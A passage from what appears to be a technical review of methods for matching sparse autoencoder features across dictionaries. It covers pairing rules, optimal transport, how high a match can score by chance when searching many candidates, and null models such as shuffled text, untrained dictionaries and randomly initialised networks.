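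Klotz and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE on bird photographs and everyday scenes, and groups of latents scored higher than single latents throughout. Part of the gain could come from searching among more candidates. A dictionary of 4,096 latents contains about 11 billion possible groups of three, and the greedy procedure can find a good fit by chance even though it examines only a tiny fraction of them. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score that the same procedure reaches with an untrained SAE.

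They also edited images to change one attribute at a time and checked whether the matched latents responded. For the birds, SAEs with higher group scores tended to respond better to the edits. For the everyday scenes, group scores had almost no correlation with the response to edits, so a good group match there was no evidence that the latents tracked the concept itself.

### Dividing a latent among several partners

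Optimal transport handles whole dictionaries at once. Suvorikova and colleagues give each latent a mass, equal to its mean squared firing strength as a share of the dictionary's total. A transport plan P then moves the mass of dictionary A onto dictionary B. The entry Pⱼₖ is the amount that goes from latent j to latent k, and the plan minimises

Σ Pⱼₖ · 2(1 − co-activationⱼₖ),

subject to two conditions. Each latent in A must send out exactly its own mass, and each latent in B must receive exactly its own. Dividing Pⱼₖ by the mass of latent j gives the fraction of j that corresponds to k.

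In the "bank" example, the original latent's squared firing strengths add up to 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30. The financial latent accounts for 5 of this and the river latent for 25. If these are the only three latents, only one plan meets both conditions, and it sends 5/6 of the original to the river latent and 1/6 to the financial one. These fractions are the squares of the two co-activations, 0.91 and 0.41. When a latent splits equally into four, no part reaches a co-activation threshold of 0.7, but the plan still sends a quarter of the original to each part.

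In the absorption example, the plan sends 64% of the general latent to its counterpart and 36% to the merged latent, which also receives all of the "lion" latent.

The fractions also depend on the direction of the comparison. In two SAEs for a very small language model, Suvorikova and colleagues found a pair of latents that both fired most on "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent almost 99% of one latent's mass to the other, but this made up only 55% of the mass the second received. One-to-one matching would pair the two latents without showing this difference.

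Transport has to send all the mass somewhere, so even a latent with no counterpart gets partners, which can hide the fact that it is new. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore define the fraction of a latent's mass that goes to partners above a chosen similarity. They also compute the transport plan with an entropy penalty, which makes the solution unique but spreads the mass out. When they compared an SAE with itself, 99.8% of the mass stayed in place under a weak penalty, but only 69% did under the stronger penalty used in their main comparison. When a latent seems to have several partners, some may therefore be artifacts of the penalty.

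Optimal transport gives the Hungarian pairing when the dictionaries have the same width, all latents have equal mass, and there is no entropy penalty. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses transport to measure the distance between two latents, then picks the nearest one instead of dividing a latent among several matches.

### How much the rule matters in practice

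Several studies found that the choice of matching method made little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues normally use best match, which takes less compute than the Hungarian algorithm and scores each feature separately. When they switched to the Hungarian algorithm, the set of matched features hardly changed (Jaccard overlap of 0.978). Paulo and Belrose prefer the Hungarian algorithm, but best match classified essentially the same fraction of features as shared. Where best match gave a higher cosine, the Hungarian algorithm had paired the nearest latent with a different one. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different data and matched 26–59% of features with maximum-cardinality matching and 25–57% with exclusive matching.

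All three comparisons used pairs of SAEs with the same architecture and width, where the pairing rules should agree most closely. They provide little evidence about a new method whose features are broader or narrower than those of an SAE. A feature may also be split even when best match and the Hungarian algorithm agree, because both give each latent a single partner and so can miss the split.

The cosine threshold t gives a rough guide to when the rules will agree. If two latents in B both have a cosine of at least t with the same latent in A, their cosine with each other is at least 2t² − 1. At t = 0.9 that is 0.62, so two latents can match the same latent only if they point in fairly similar directions. When no two latents share a match, every rule in the table except the Hungarian algorithm picks the same pairs. The Hungarian algorithm can still drop a good pair, but only if the replacement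 pairs have a higher total cosine. At the usual threshold of t = 0.7, the bound is −0.02, so even nearly orthogonal latents can share a match, and agreement between the rules has to be checked for each pair of dictionaries.

Pairings based on different scores may not agree. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that Hungarian pairings from encoder and decoder directions eventually coincide if both sets of directions converge to the same well-separated features. The two pairings can also agree on a partner whose cosine is low, so the paper counts a feature as shared only if both cosines pass a threshold. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared Hungarian pairings based on decoder cosine with those based on firing patterns across 50,000 images. Both ranked the dictionary-learning methods in the same order of consistency, which supports the ranking but doesn't show that the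 individual pairs were the same.

The pairing rule can also change a conclusion. Suvorikova and colleagues asked whether five SAEs agreed less on texts about families than on texts about animals. The average co-activation of Hungarian pairs showed no clear difference. The share of latents whose best match reached 0.7 was 28.7% for families and 30.9% for animals, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Neither result is wrong, because these are different quantities, but a researcher who reported only one would give an answer that depended on which one they chose.

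A stricter pairing rule can raise precision but find fewer correct pairs. *CHORUS* (2026), a paper on decoding what people see from brain recordings, compared two rules on data where the correct pairs were known. The Hungarian algorithm kept 200 pairs, of which 147 were correct on average. The stricter rule, mutual nearest neighbour matching, kept about 134, of which 105 were correct. This raised precision from 73% to 78% but lost more than a quarter of the correct pairs.

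That drawback matters most when the claim is about missing features. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compared SAEs trained on language models before and after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. It used best match, mutual nearest neighbour and greedy matching at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. Its main measure was mutual nearest neighbour at 0.7, chosen because it is the most conservative of the three. Because this measure counts fewer features as surviving, it counts more as lost.

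In one condition, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues infer that pruning destroys generic features first. They may be right, but a frequent feature that had split or been partly absorbed could also count as destroyed. Group matching or a transport plan would help distinguish these cases.

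## How good a match does chance produce, and how does that grow with the search?

Every pairing rule starts from high scores, but in a large enough dictionary some scores are high by chance. The number of candidates affects how high these chance scores get less than one might expect. The number of dimensions matters much more for cosines, and how often the latents fire matters most for activation correlations.

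### The best of 24,576 random directions

If we rotate the space so that method A's feature lies along the first axis, the cosine between that feature and a single unrelated latent is the latent's first coordinate. The squares of a unit vector's 768 coordinates add up to 1, so if the latent is equally likely to point anywhere, each square averages 1/768. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036.

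*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution of the cosine between unrelated vectors, which is close to normal in so many dimensions. It treats three standard deviations, or 0.108, as the threshold for a significant cosine. That is reasonable for a single pair, because only about one unrelated pair in 740 exceeds it. But in a search over 24,576 unrelated latents, about 33 would exceed it by chance.

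The best of N cosines is below a value t only if all N are. If F(t) is the probability that one random cosine is below t, and the latents are independent, the probability that the best one is below t is F(t)^N. Solving F(t)^N = 0.5 for t gives the median best score, and solving F(t)^N = 0.95 gives the score that chance exceeds only 5% of the time.

| Best of 24,576 unrelated latents | Probability that a given latent exceeds it | Standard deviations above 0 | Cosine |
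|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) score | 2.8 in 100,000 | 4.0 | 0.14 |
| 5% cut-off | 2.1 in a million | 4.6 | 0.17 |

There is also a formula simple enough for a pocket calculator. The probability that a random cosine exceeds t falls roughly as exp(−d·t²/2), where d is the number of dimensions, so about N·exp(−d·t²/2) latents should exceed t. This number reaches 1 at

t = √(2 ln N / d),

which is 0.16 in the running example. The approximation leaves out a factor that makes high cosines rarer still, so the result is a little above the typical best score.

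Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, proves a more general version. For any N directions and one more chosen uniformly at random, the largest absolute cosine between the random direction and the others is very unlikely to be much above √(1 − N^(−2/(d−1))), which is also 0.16 here. The N directions can have any arrangement, so the result applies to the latents of a trained dictionary, which nobody expects to be independent. If many latents are near-duplicates, their cosines tend to exceed t together, which lowers the probability that at least one does.

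By this standard, the cosine of 0.35 in the running example is not a coincidence. It is almost ten standard deviations above 0, and the probability that the best of 24,576 random latents would reach it is about 10⁻¹⁹.

### More candidates or fewer dimensions

The chance level grows slowly with the number of candidates, N, because N appears in the formula only inside a logarithm and a square root. Doubling the chance level requires raising N to its fourth power, which takes 24,576 latents to about 4 × 10¹⁷. Dividing the number of dimensions by four also doubles it. The table gives the 5% cut-off for the best cosine.

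| Dimensions | 1 candidate | 1,000 candidates | 24,576 candidates | 1 million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 160 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has 34 million features. Even searching that many candidates would raise the cut-off in 768 dimensions to only 0.21.

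An early forum post, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, shows how much the dimension matters. It used SAEs with 256 to 8,192 latents, trained on the 128 MLP neurons of a layer in a very small language model. For each latent in the 1,024-latent dictionary, it recorded the highest cosine with any in the 8,192-latent dictionary. The scores had two peaks, near 1 and near 0.3.

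With 8,192 random directions in 128 dimensions, the distribution of the best cosine peaks at about 0.32, so chance alone can explain a score of 0.3. The post tested this by simulation, filling dictionaries of the same sizes as the trained ones with random numbers. Below 0.5, the distribution of scores was nearly the same as in the trained dictionaries. Doubling the number of random candidates raises a typical score by only about 0.014, but it made the match between the two distributions clearly worse.

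So a cosine of 0.35 means very different things in the two settings. With 8,192 candidates in 128 dimensions, the best score by chance is at least that high about 18% of the time.

According to the post, the latents in the low peak could be dead, reflect noise in training, or be meaningful features that the larger dictionary had missed. A chance-level score is compatible with all three explanations.

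Because the chance level depends on dimension, average best-match scores are also hard to compare across models. Suppose 30% of a dictionary's latents have a true counterpart with a cosine of 0.9, and the rest score at the chance level. With 24,576 candidates in 768 dimensions, the average best cosine is about 0.37. With 8,192 candidates in 128 dimensions, it is about 0.50, even though the true overlap is the same.

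### When directions crowd together

All these figures assume that at least one of the two directions is equally likely to point anywhere, which is doubtful for two methods trained on the same activations. Both are likely to place their directions where the activations vary most. If that region has far fewer than 768 dimensions, the match expected by chance depends on the smaller number.

If both sets of directions lie in the same 50 dimensions, the best of 24,576 unrelated latents typically has a cosine of 0.53, and the 5% cut-off is 0.59, not far below the customary threshold of 0.7. In about 33 dimensions, the cut-off would reach 0.7. Chance produces the running example's cosine of 0.35 more easily, since 0.35 is at the cut-off in about 160 dimensions and is the typical best chance score in about 125.

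Researchers can estimate this effective dimension from the cosines between unrelated directions. In d dimensions, the squared cosines average 1/d, so an average of 0.02 suggests 50 effective dimensions. Arbitrary pairs are usually good enough for this estimate because most pairs are unrelated.

This estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose every direction has a cosine of 0.5 with one common axis and is otherwise random. Any two directions then have a cosine of about 0.25 from the common axis alone. The average squared cosine would give 16 effective dimensions and a cut-off of nearly 0.9, but the true cut-off is 0.37. The typical best score is 0.36, so a score of 0.35 would again be unremarkable. Removing the common component from every direction before comparing them solves the problem. The estimated cut-off is too low if the latents form many small, tight clusters, because these hardly affect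 the average but give a feature close neighbours that are not its counterpart.

It is less clear whether crowding is a serious problem in practice. The latents in the post's low peak behaved as if they could point anywhere in 128 dimensions, but they came from one layer of a tiny model. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* compared dictionaries of 8,192 latents in 512 dimensions and found that no pair reached 0.7 after one dictionary was randomly rotated. This follows from the arithmetic alone, since even the best of all 67 million pairs should then reach only about 0.24. The rotation keeps the arrangement of latents within each dictionary, but it turns one dictionary away from the region that the two might share, so it can't detect crowding there.

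The paper also reports a baseline without rotation, which is each feature's highest similarity to several randomly chosen other features. The real best-match scores were clearly higher than this baseline in SAEs where 64 or 128 latents could fire on each token, but the two distributions overlapped when 256 could fire.

### Rare latents

A Pearson correlation is also a cosine, so the same mathematics should apply to it, with the number of inputs n replacing the number of dimensions. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) uses this link to apply results about correlations to angles. With 10,000 tokens and 24,576 candidates, the formula √(2 ln N / n) gives 0.045, which would make almost any visible correlation significant.

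The formula is badly wrong for sparse latents. Suppose every latent fires on 2 random tokens out of 10,000, always at the same strength. The probability that a given pair of latents shares at least one token is about 2 × 2 / 10,000, or 0.0004, so about ten of 24,576 candidates will share a token with the feature by chance. Each of these has half its firings in common with the feature, which gives a correlation of 0.5. The best correlation is therefore almost certain to be at least 0.5, more than ten times what the formula predicts.

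Uneven firing strengths make this worse. If each latent fires at strength 3 on one of its tokens and at strength 1 on the other, two latents that share only their strong token have a correlation of 0.9, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.7. The chance of finding at least one such partner among the 24,576 is about 91%.

Zhang's bound for correlations doesn't rule this out, because it requires the variable on one side to be normally distributed, and a latent that is inactive on 9,998 of 10,000 tokens is far from normal.

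More text helps a great deal. The next table keeps the firing rate at 2 in 10,000 and the strength constant.

| Tokens in the sample | Firings per latent | Typical best correlation by chance | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.0045 |

Even with a million tokens, chance produces matches about twice as good as the formula predicts. The formula becomes accurate only when unrelated latents share many tokens by chance. At this firing rate, two unrelated latents share an average of only one token in 25 million.

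Requiring a minimum number of firings is therefore a simple protection. *Neighbor Crowding* restricts its analysis to latents that fire at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, because its statistics are unreliable for rarer ones. Among 8,192 unrelated latents that just meet this minimum and fire at constant strength, the best correlation would typically be 0.01. The paper's matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 in two of its three settings, so accidental overlap of this kind can't explain those matches.

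Another assumption is that tokens are independent. *PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) gives an example of what happens without independence. They trained SAEs with 512 latents on physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation, and searched for the latent that best tracked a given term of the equation across 4,000 points in space and time. For comparison, they ran the same search on untrained networks and on networks that had learned other equations.

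With 4,000 independent points, the 5% cut-off for the best of 512 absolute correlations would be about 0.06. In the comparison networks, the 95th percentile was between 0.47 and 0.89, depending on the term. Latents and physical quantities both vary smoothly in these networks, so each point adds little information beyond its neighbours. Scores this high would be expected from only about 12 to 60 independent points, although some of the similarity may be real, since solutions to different equations can resemble each other. One latent's correlation of 0.98 with its term is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison networks reached 0.89.

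Tokens in a text are not independent. A latent for legal language may fire hundreds of times in one contract and nowhere else in the sample. The number of documents in which a latent fires is therefore probably a better measure of how much evidence there is than the number of tokens on which it fires.

### Everything that enlarges the search

The candidate set is often larger than a single dictionary. Suppose the researcher in the running example trains five SAEs with different seeds for each of the twelve layers, searches them all, and tries both encoder and decoder cosine. The search then covers about 2.9 million candidates, 120 times as many as a search of one SAE with one cosine measure.

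In 768 dimensions, the correct cut-off rises only from 0.17 to 0.20. But if a researcher keeps the cut-off at 0.17, each of the 120 searches has a 5% probability of producing a false match, and the probability of at least one would be 99.8% if the searches were independent. In practice, the same features recur across seeds and neighbouring layers, so the effective number of candidates is smaller and the error rate is somewhat lower.

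In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied this effect for entire layers. Researchers often compare two models by scoring every layer of one against every layer of the other and reporting the highest score. Gröger and colleagues generated artificial models whose layers contained only independent random numbers, so any similarity between them was due to chance. The highest score was systematically greater for models with 128 layers than for models with 2.

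They then re-examined a published claim that language models become more similar to vision models as they become more capable. Under linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used similarity measure, the correlation between similarity and capability was 0.86. It fell to 0.45 after a correction for the search over layers and for the similarity that wide layers show by chance. The correction hardly changed measures of whether the models agree on which inputs are close neighbours, so it did not remove every trend.

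Illustrating the similarity of two dictionaries with only their closest pair is also a search, with every pair as a candidate. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, derive the distribution of the highest correlation among all pairs in a set of random variables. For two unrelated dictionaries of 24,576 random directions each, the closest pair would typically have a cosine of 0.21, compared with 0.14 for the best match to a single latent.

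Thresholds can enlarge the search in two ways. Trying ten firing thresholds for each latent gives up to ten times as many candidates. If the researcher chooses the similarity threshold for a match after seeing the scores, the risk of a false match is that of the most lenient threshold they would have accepted, even though the scores don't change.

Searching for groups of latents has a much larger effect. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derive how well the best combination of s candidates can fit an unrelated variable. If the candidates are independent and the sample is large, the squared correlation is approximately the sum of the s largest squares among N standard normal variables, divided by the sample size n. The same calculation works for directions, with the dimension d in place of n. A weighted sum of three unrelated latents from the 24,576 can reach a cosine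 of about 0.25 with method A's feature, and a weighted sum of ten about 0.4. A cosine of 0.4 from ten latents together is therefore not evidence that they reproduce the feature, even if the directions use all 768 dimensions.

Chance can produce very high correlations when the sample is small. Fan and colleagues use data on 90 people in which a standard selection method picked 25 of 47,292 gene-activity measurements to predict the activity of one gene. The fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the observed ones. By Zhang's formula, the best single measurement could reach about 0.47 by chance. A rough calculation that applies the formula at every step suggests that adding 25 independent measurements one at a time, all unrelated to the target gene, could produce a correlation above 0.99. Real gene measurements are correlated with each other, so the true figure may be lower, but 0.92 alone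 is clearly not strong evidence of a real relationship.

### Chance inflation and real gains from width

A wider dictionary offers more candidates and may also have learned more features. Either can raise the best-match score, but only having learned more features is a reason to prefer the wider dictionary.

Klotz and colleagues used an untrained SAE as a baseline, which measures the inflation directly. Its score against the human labels rose steadily as its width grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. The score rose for bird photographs and everyday scenes, with two vision encoders, and for single latents as well as groups.

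Wider SAEs probably produce better chance matches partly because each latent fires less often, as well as because there are more candidates. In the untrained SAE, 32 latents fire on each image at every width, so an average latent fires on 25% of images at a width of 128 and on 0.8% at 4,096. Some labels, such as purple underparts, are rare, and a latent that rarely fires is more likely to match a rare label by chance.

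Subtracting this baseline at each width changes the conclusions. On the bird photographs with one encoder, the corrected group scores of the three types of SAE that fix the number of active latents peaked at widths of 256, 512 and 2,048 respectively, then declined. The score of a fourth type, which learns a firing threshold for each latent, was still rising at 4,096. On everyday scenes with the other encoder, this fourth type had a corrected score close to zero at widths of 128 and 256, so chance could account for nearly all of its raw score. With an alternative matching rule based on firing strengths, single latents from trained SAEs scored below the untrained baseline on the birds.

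The correction is imperfect because an untrained SAE still responds to image content, so its score may include some real association as well as luck. Subtracting an average also doesn't measure how much the chance score varies, which a significance test would need.

For decoder cosines in 768 dimensions, searching a wider dictionary raises chance scores only slightly. Near 24,576 latents, each doubling of the width raises the typical chance score by about 0.006. If doubling the width raised the average best cosine from 0.60 to 0.65, the wider dictionary would almost certainly contain better counterparts. Even in 50 effective dimensions, a doubling raises the chance score by about 0.018, well short of that 0.05 increase.

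In the Pythia 160M SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared across seeds, the average best cosine fell as the width increased. Chance alone would have raised it slightly, so the true agreement between seeds must have fallen by at least as much as the measured average did.

The forum post found a similar decline when it compared dictionaries of different widths with the same 8,192-latent dictionary, which gave every latent the same number of candidates and the same chance level. More than 90% of the latents in the 256-latent dictionary had a high best cosine, compared with less than 25% in the 4,096-latent dictionary. The number of high-scoring latents still rose with width, so the wider dictionaries had learned more features that the largest one also contained. They also had an even larger number of latents that matched it no better than random directions would.

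## What should a match be compared with?

The cut-off of 0.17 in the running example assumes that an unrelated latent could point anywhere in 768 dimensions. Other definitions of "unrelated" give other cut-offs. Researchers specify the definition by choosing a null model, which is a version of the data, the dictionary or the network that lacks the correspondence they want to test for. They then run the whole matching procedure on it, including the search. If the real score is higher than the null scores, the comparison shows only that the real score depends on something the null model removed.

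| Null model | What it preserves | What it destroys | What a rejection means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | The numbers of candidates and dimensions | Any preference for some directions over others | The match is closer than evenly scattered directions would produce |
| Random directions with the data's covariance | Also the regions where the activations vary most | The latents' individual directions | The agreement goes beyond a shared preference for those regions |
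| Activations shuffled across single tokens | How often and how strongly each latent fires | Which inputs it fires on, and its bursts within documents | Very little, because unrelated latents can pass this test |
| Whole documents shuffled, or a circular shift | Also the bursts | The alignment of the two dictionaries on the text | The latents respond to something related in the text |
| An untrained or frozen dictionary on the real network | The network, its activations and the text | Some or all of what the dictionary learned | The match depends on the dictionary's training |
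| A trained dictionary on a randomly initialised network | The text, the architecture and the dictionary's training | Everything the network learned | The match depends on what the network learned, not just on the text |

The null model has to change something the score depends on. A decoder cosine depends only on the weights, so shuffling the inputs doesn't change it. Replacing the decoder directions has the same problem when the score is an activation correlation.

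### Random directions

The running example's cosine of 0.35 is easily high enough to reject the first null model. The second null model allows for directions that are concentrated in a few dimensions. The researcher draws vectors from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations and scales each to length 1. Suppose 50 of the 768 dimensions carry 90% of the variance in equal shares, and method A's feature follows the same distribution. The typical best score by chance is then about 0.48, so 0.35 would not be high enough to reject this null model.

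Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two kinds of random direction on a layer of Gemma 2 2B. They fixed an SAE's decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. The SAE then explained 43% of the variance in the activations with evenly scattered directions and 57% with directions matching the data's covariance. When they fixed the encoder directions instead, the order reversed, with 48% for evenly scattered directions and 11% for covariance-matched ones. Matching the covariance therefore doesn't always give a stronger baseline, so running both and reporting the one with the higher scores is safer.

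### Shuffled text and exchangeability

For firing patterns, the simplest null model pairs one dictionary's activations on each token with the other dictionary's activations on a random token. The researcher repeats the search on B shuffled copies of the data and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real data) / (B + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this formula for tests of interpretability findings in general. The added 1 counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be zero. The smallest possible p is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

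The formula is valid if the real data and the shuffled copies are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, which means that swapping any of them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. The real score is then equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it comes first with probability 1/(B + 1). Nothing has to be normally distributed, but the shuffling must destroy only the correspondence being tested.

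Shuffling single tokens also destroys the clustering of a latent's firings within documents. Suppose a sample has 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and every latent fires in 10 random documents, on a random half of the tokens in each, for a total of 5,000 firings. About one unrelated pair in ten shares a document by chance, and the two latents then fire together on about 250 tokens. Shuffling scatters the firings over all million tokens, so an unrelated pair overlaps on about 25 tokens, with a standard deviation of 5. An overlap of 250 then appears practically impossible by chance, even though about one unrelated pair in ten has an overlap of about that size.

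Searching a dictionary for the best match makes the error worse. The best of 24,576 unrelated latents typically shares three documents with the feature, which gives a correlation of about 0.15. Shuffling single tokens gives a typical best correlation of only about 0.005. Almost every search would therefore return the smallest p-value the formula allows, even if the other dictionary contained nothing related to the feature.

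Shuffling whole documents solves this problem because each latent keeps its bursts. In the example, it gives the correct typical best score of 0.15. The documents have to be equal in length, or cut to equal length, and unrelated. If the sample contains twenty near-identical contracts, for instance, the researcher should move them as a single block.

If the text doesn't divide into documents, a circular shift can slide one dictionary's entire record of activations along the text by a random distance and move whatever runs off the end back to the beginning. The distance has to be longer than the stretches over which a topic persists. The test is only approximate if the text's statistics vary from one part to another, as in a file that is half code and half prose.

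The size of the shift affects what a rejection means. Shifting activations only within each document keeps the topics aligned, so a rejection means that the two latents agree about particular tokens. If whole documents are shuffled instead, a shared topic can be enough for a rejection. For example, a latent for the word "plaintiff" and a latent for contract dates both fire in legal documents, so with enough text the test would reject this null model even though they are different features.

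### Untrained and frozen dictionaries

An untrained or partly trained dictionary shows how well a search does on the real activations without fully learned latents. Examples include Klotz and colleagues' untrained SAEs and Li's SAEs with random decoder directions. Korznikov and colleagues used such baselines to check the standard evidence that SAEs find meaningful features.

They trained three restricted SAEs alongside each ordinary one. One had its decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and another had its encoder directions fixed instead. In the third, the "soft-frozen" SAE, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The table gives results for one SAE architecture with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using the better kind of random direction for each baseline.

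| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Accuracy of the best single latent at detecting a concept | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Success at changing one fact without changing others | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 for how well a language model could explain its latents, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that the standard measures aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

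The baselines match the trained SAE only loosely, and none equals it on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on detecting concepts, and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on changing facts. Across all the layers, models and architectures tested with three seeds, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on detecting concepts and 20 of 30 on changing facts. The differences are often small, however, and a researcher who looked only at the trained SAE's scores would have credited training with far more than it added.

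The soft-frozen SAE is also only partly random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature. The best of 73,728 random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.1.

This makes soft-frozen SAEs a poor null model for matching. Decoder directions from two such SAEs with different random starts could both turn towards the same feature and have a cosine of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other, about the score in the running example. That match would reflect a feature both SAEs had learned. If the SAEs had the same random start, the part of it they both kept would give a cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 even if they had learned nothing in common. Dictionaries in a matching test should therefore start from different random values, and a fully frozen decoder is a better baseline.

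Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active in each example, and some were far more common than others. The four SAE architectures each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

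In an easier version with equally common features, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while another architecture, BatchTopK, found only three with a cosine above 0.8. Unlike real features, these were independent, and TopK had no similar advantage on the real model. Still, the experiment shows a dictionary can reconstruct activations well even when most of its directions are wrong. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a latent with no match in another dictionary is a real feature.

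### Randomly initialised networks

The last null model in the table is a dictionary trained on an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. Some randomised versions kept the learned token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, while others had random embeddings too. As a control, they gave a trained network a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

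They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model write an explanation of each latent and use it to judge which tokens the latent fires on. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest model, where the random networks scored lower.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest firings were spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random networks. Latents in random networks fired on single words such as "tasks" or "trainers", which are easy to explain. Only the trained networks had latents that fired on many different words and still had accurate explanations. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average explanation score is not evidence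 of learned computation, not that SAEs find nothing in trained networks.

The same problem can affect matching. Suppose method A has a feature for the word "tasks" that correlates at 0.95 with an SAE latent, and equally well with a latent from a random network. The match is genuine, since both methods detect the word, but it isn't evidence of what the trained network computes. Researchers can make this comparison only with firing patterns, because the random network's coordinates differ from the trained network's.

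*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a brain scan in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs, makes a general case for such comparisons. Researchers infer explanations of a network from a limited sample of its activity, so those explanations are statistical estimates. Many methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanism to find. Comparing a result with random guessing doesn't reveal this problem, because even a random network passes on structure from its input. But researchers can rebuild a network with any part randomised, often easily, to test a finding against a specific alternative.

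The paper tries this on probes. In BERT, an older language model from Google, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

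A third test used probes on Pythia-160m to predict a place's location from its name. The token embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After the embeddings passed through random layers, the last layer still accounted for about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about location beyond what its embeddings contained. If trained layers don't do significantly better than this null model, the information may still be present, but those layers may not have added it.

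### Borrowed nulls

Training is partly random, so researchers can also compare a difference between two models with the differences between reruns of the same training recipe. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) did this for finetuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. For each version, they recorded which SAE latents in one layer fired together with which latents in a later layer, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two versions is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap of their links.

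Supervised finetuning, which trains a model on example answers, moved the model a distance of 0.057–0.061 from the original, but two versions that differed only in random seed were 0.034–0.038 apart. Someone who compared the original with only one finetuned version would have attributed all of that distance to finetuning.

Chen and colleagues warn against borrowing a null, which here means judging one recipe by another recipe's reruns. Supervised finetuning had an effect of 17.8 standard deviations when compared with its own reruns and 19.8 when compared with those of a reinforcement-learning recipe. In an earlier set of measurements, the corresponding figures were 19.9 and 15.9. The effect was so large that the conclusion was the same each time. But the borrowed null overstated the effect in one set and understated it in the other, so researchers can't assume it is conservative.

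When the effect is smaller, the way the reruns are done can change the result. Chen and colleagues also finetuned the model on pairs of better and worse answers. When every rerun saw the data in the same order, the distances between reruns had a standard deviation of 0.0012, and one of four versions was farther from the original than any two reruns were from each other. When each rerun had its own order, the standard deviation rose to 0.0019, and none of four versions exceeded the largest distance between reruns. The first null distribution was probably too narrow because it left out the variation caused by data order.

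The type of GPU also affected the results. For this recipe, Chen and colleagues at first found that zero, two and four of the four versions stood out after 12, 29 and 60 training steps, which looked like an effect that grew with training. But they had processed the original model on a different type of GPU from most of the finetuned ones, so the models were not exchangeable. When they repeated the measurements on a single type of GPU, the counts were three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim.

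Exchangeability also limits what a few reruns can establish. If the original model is exchangeable with k reruns, the chance that it differs from all of them by more than they differ from each other can be as high as 1/(k + 1). Four reruns therefore can't give a p-value below 0.2, however large the effect. The six pairs they form share runs, so they aren't six independent observations. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 versions with supervised finetuning, and all of them stood out, giving a p-value of 1/21.

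Published rates of agreement between seeds may not apply to other setups. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30% describes SAEs of one width on one layer of Llama 3 8B. It can't serve as the baseline for a crosscoder or for an SAE of another width, because reruns of those might agree much more or much less.

### What remains after the null is rejected

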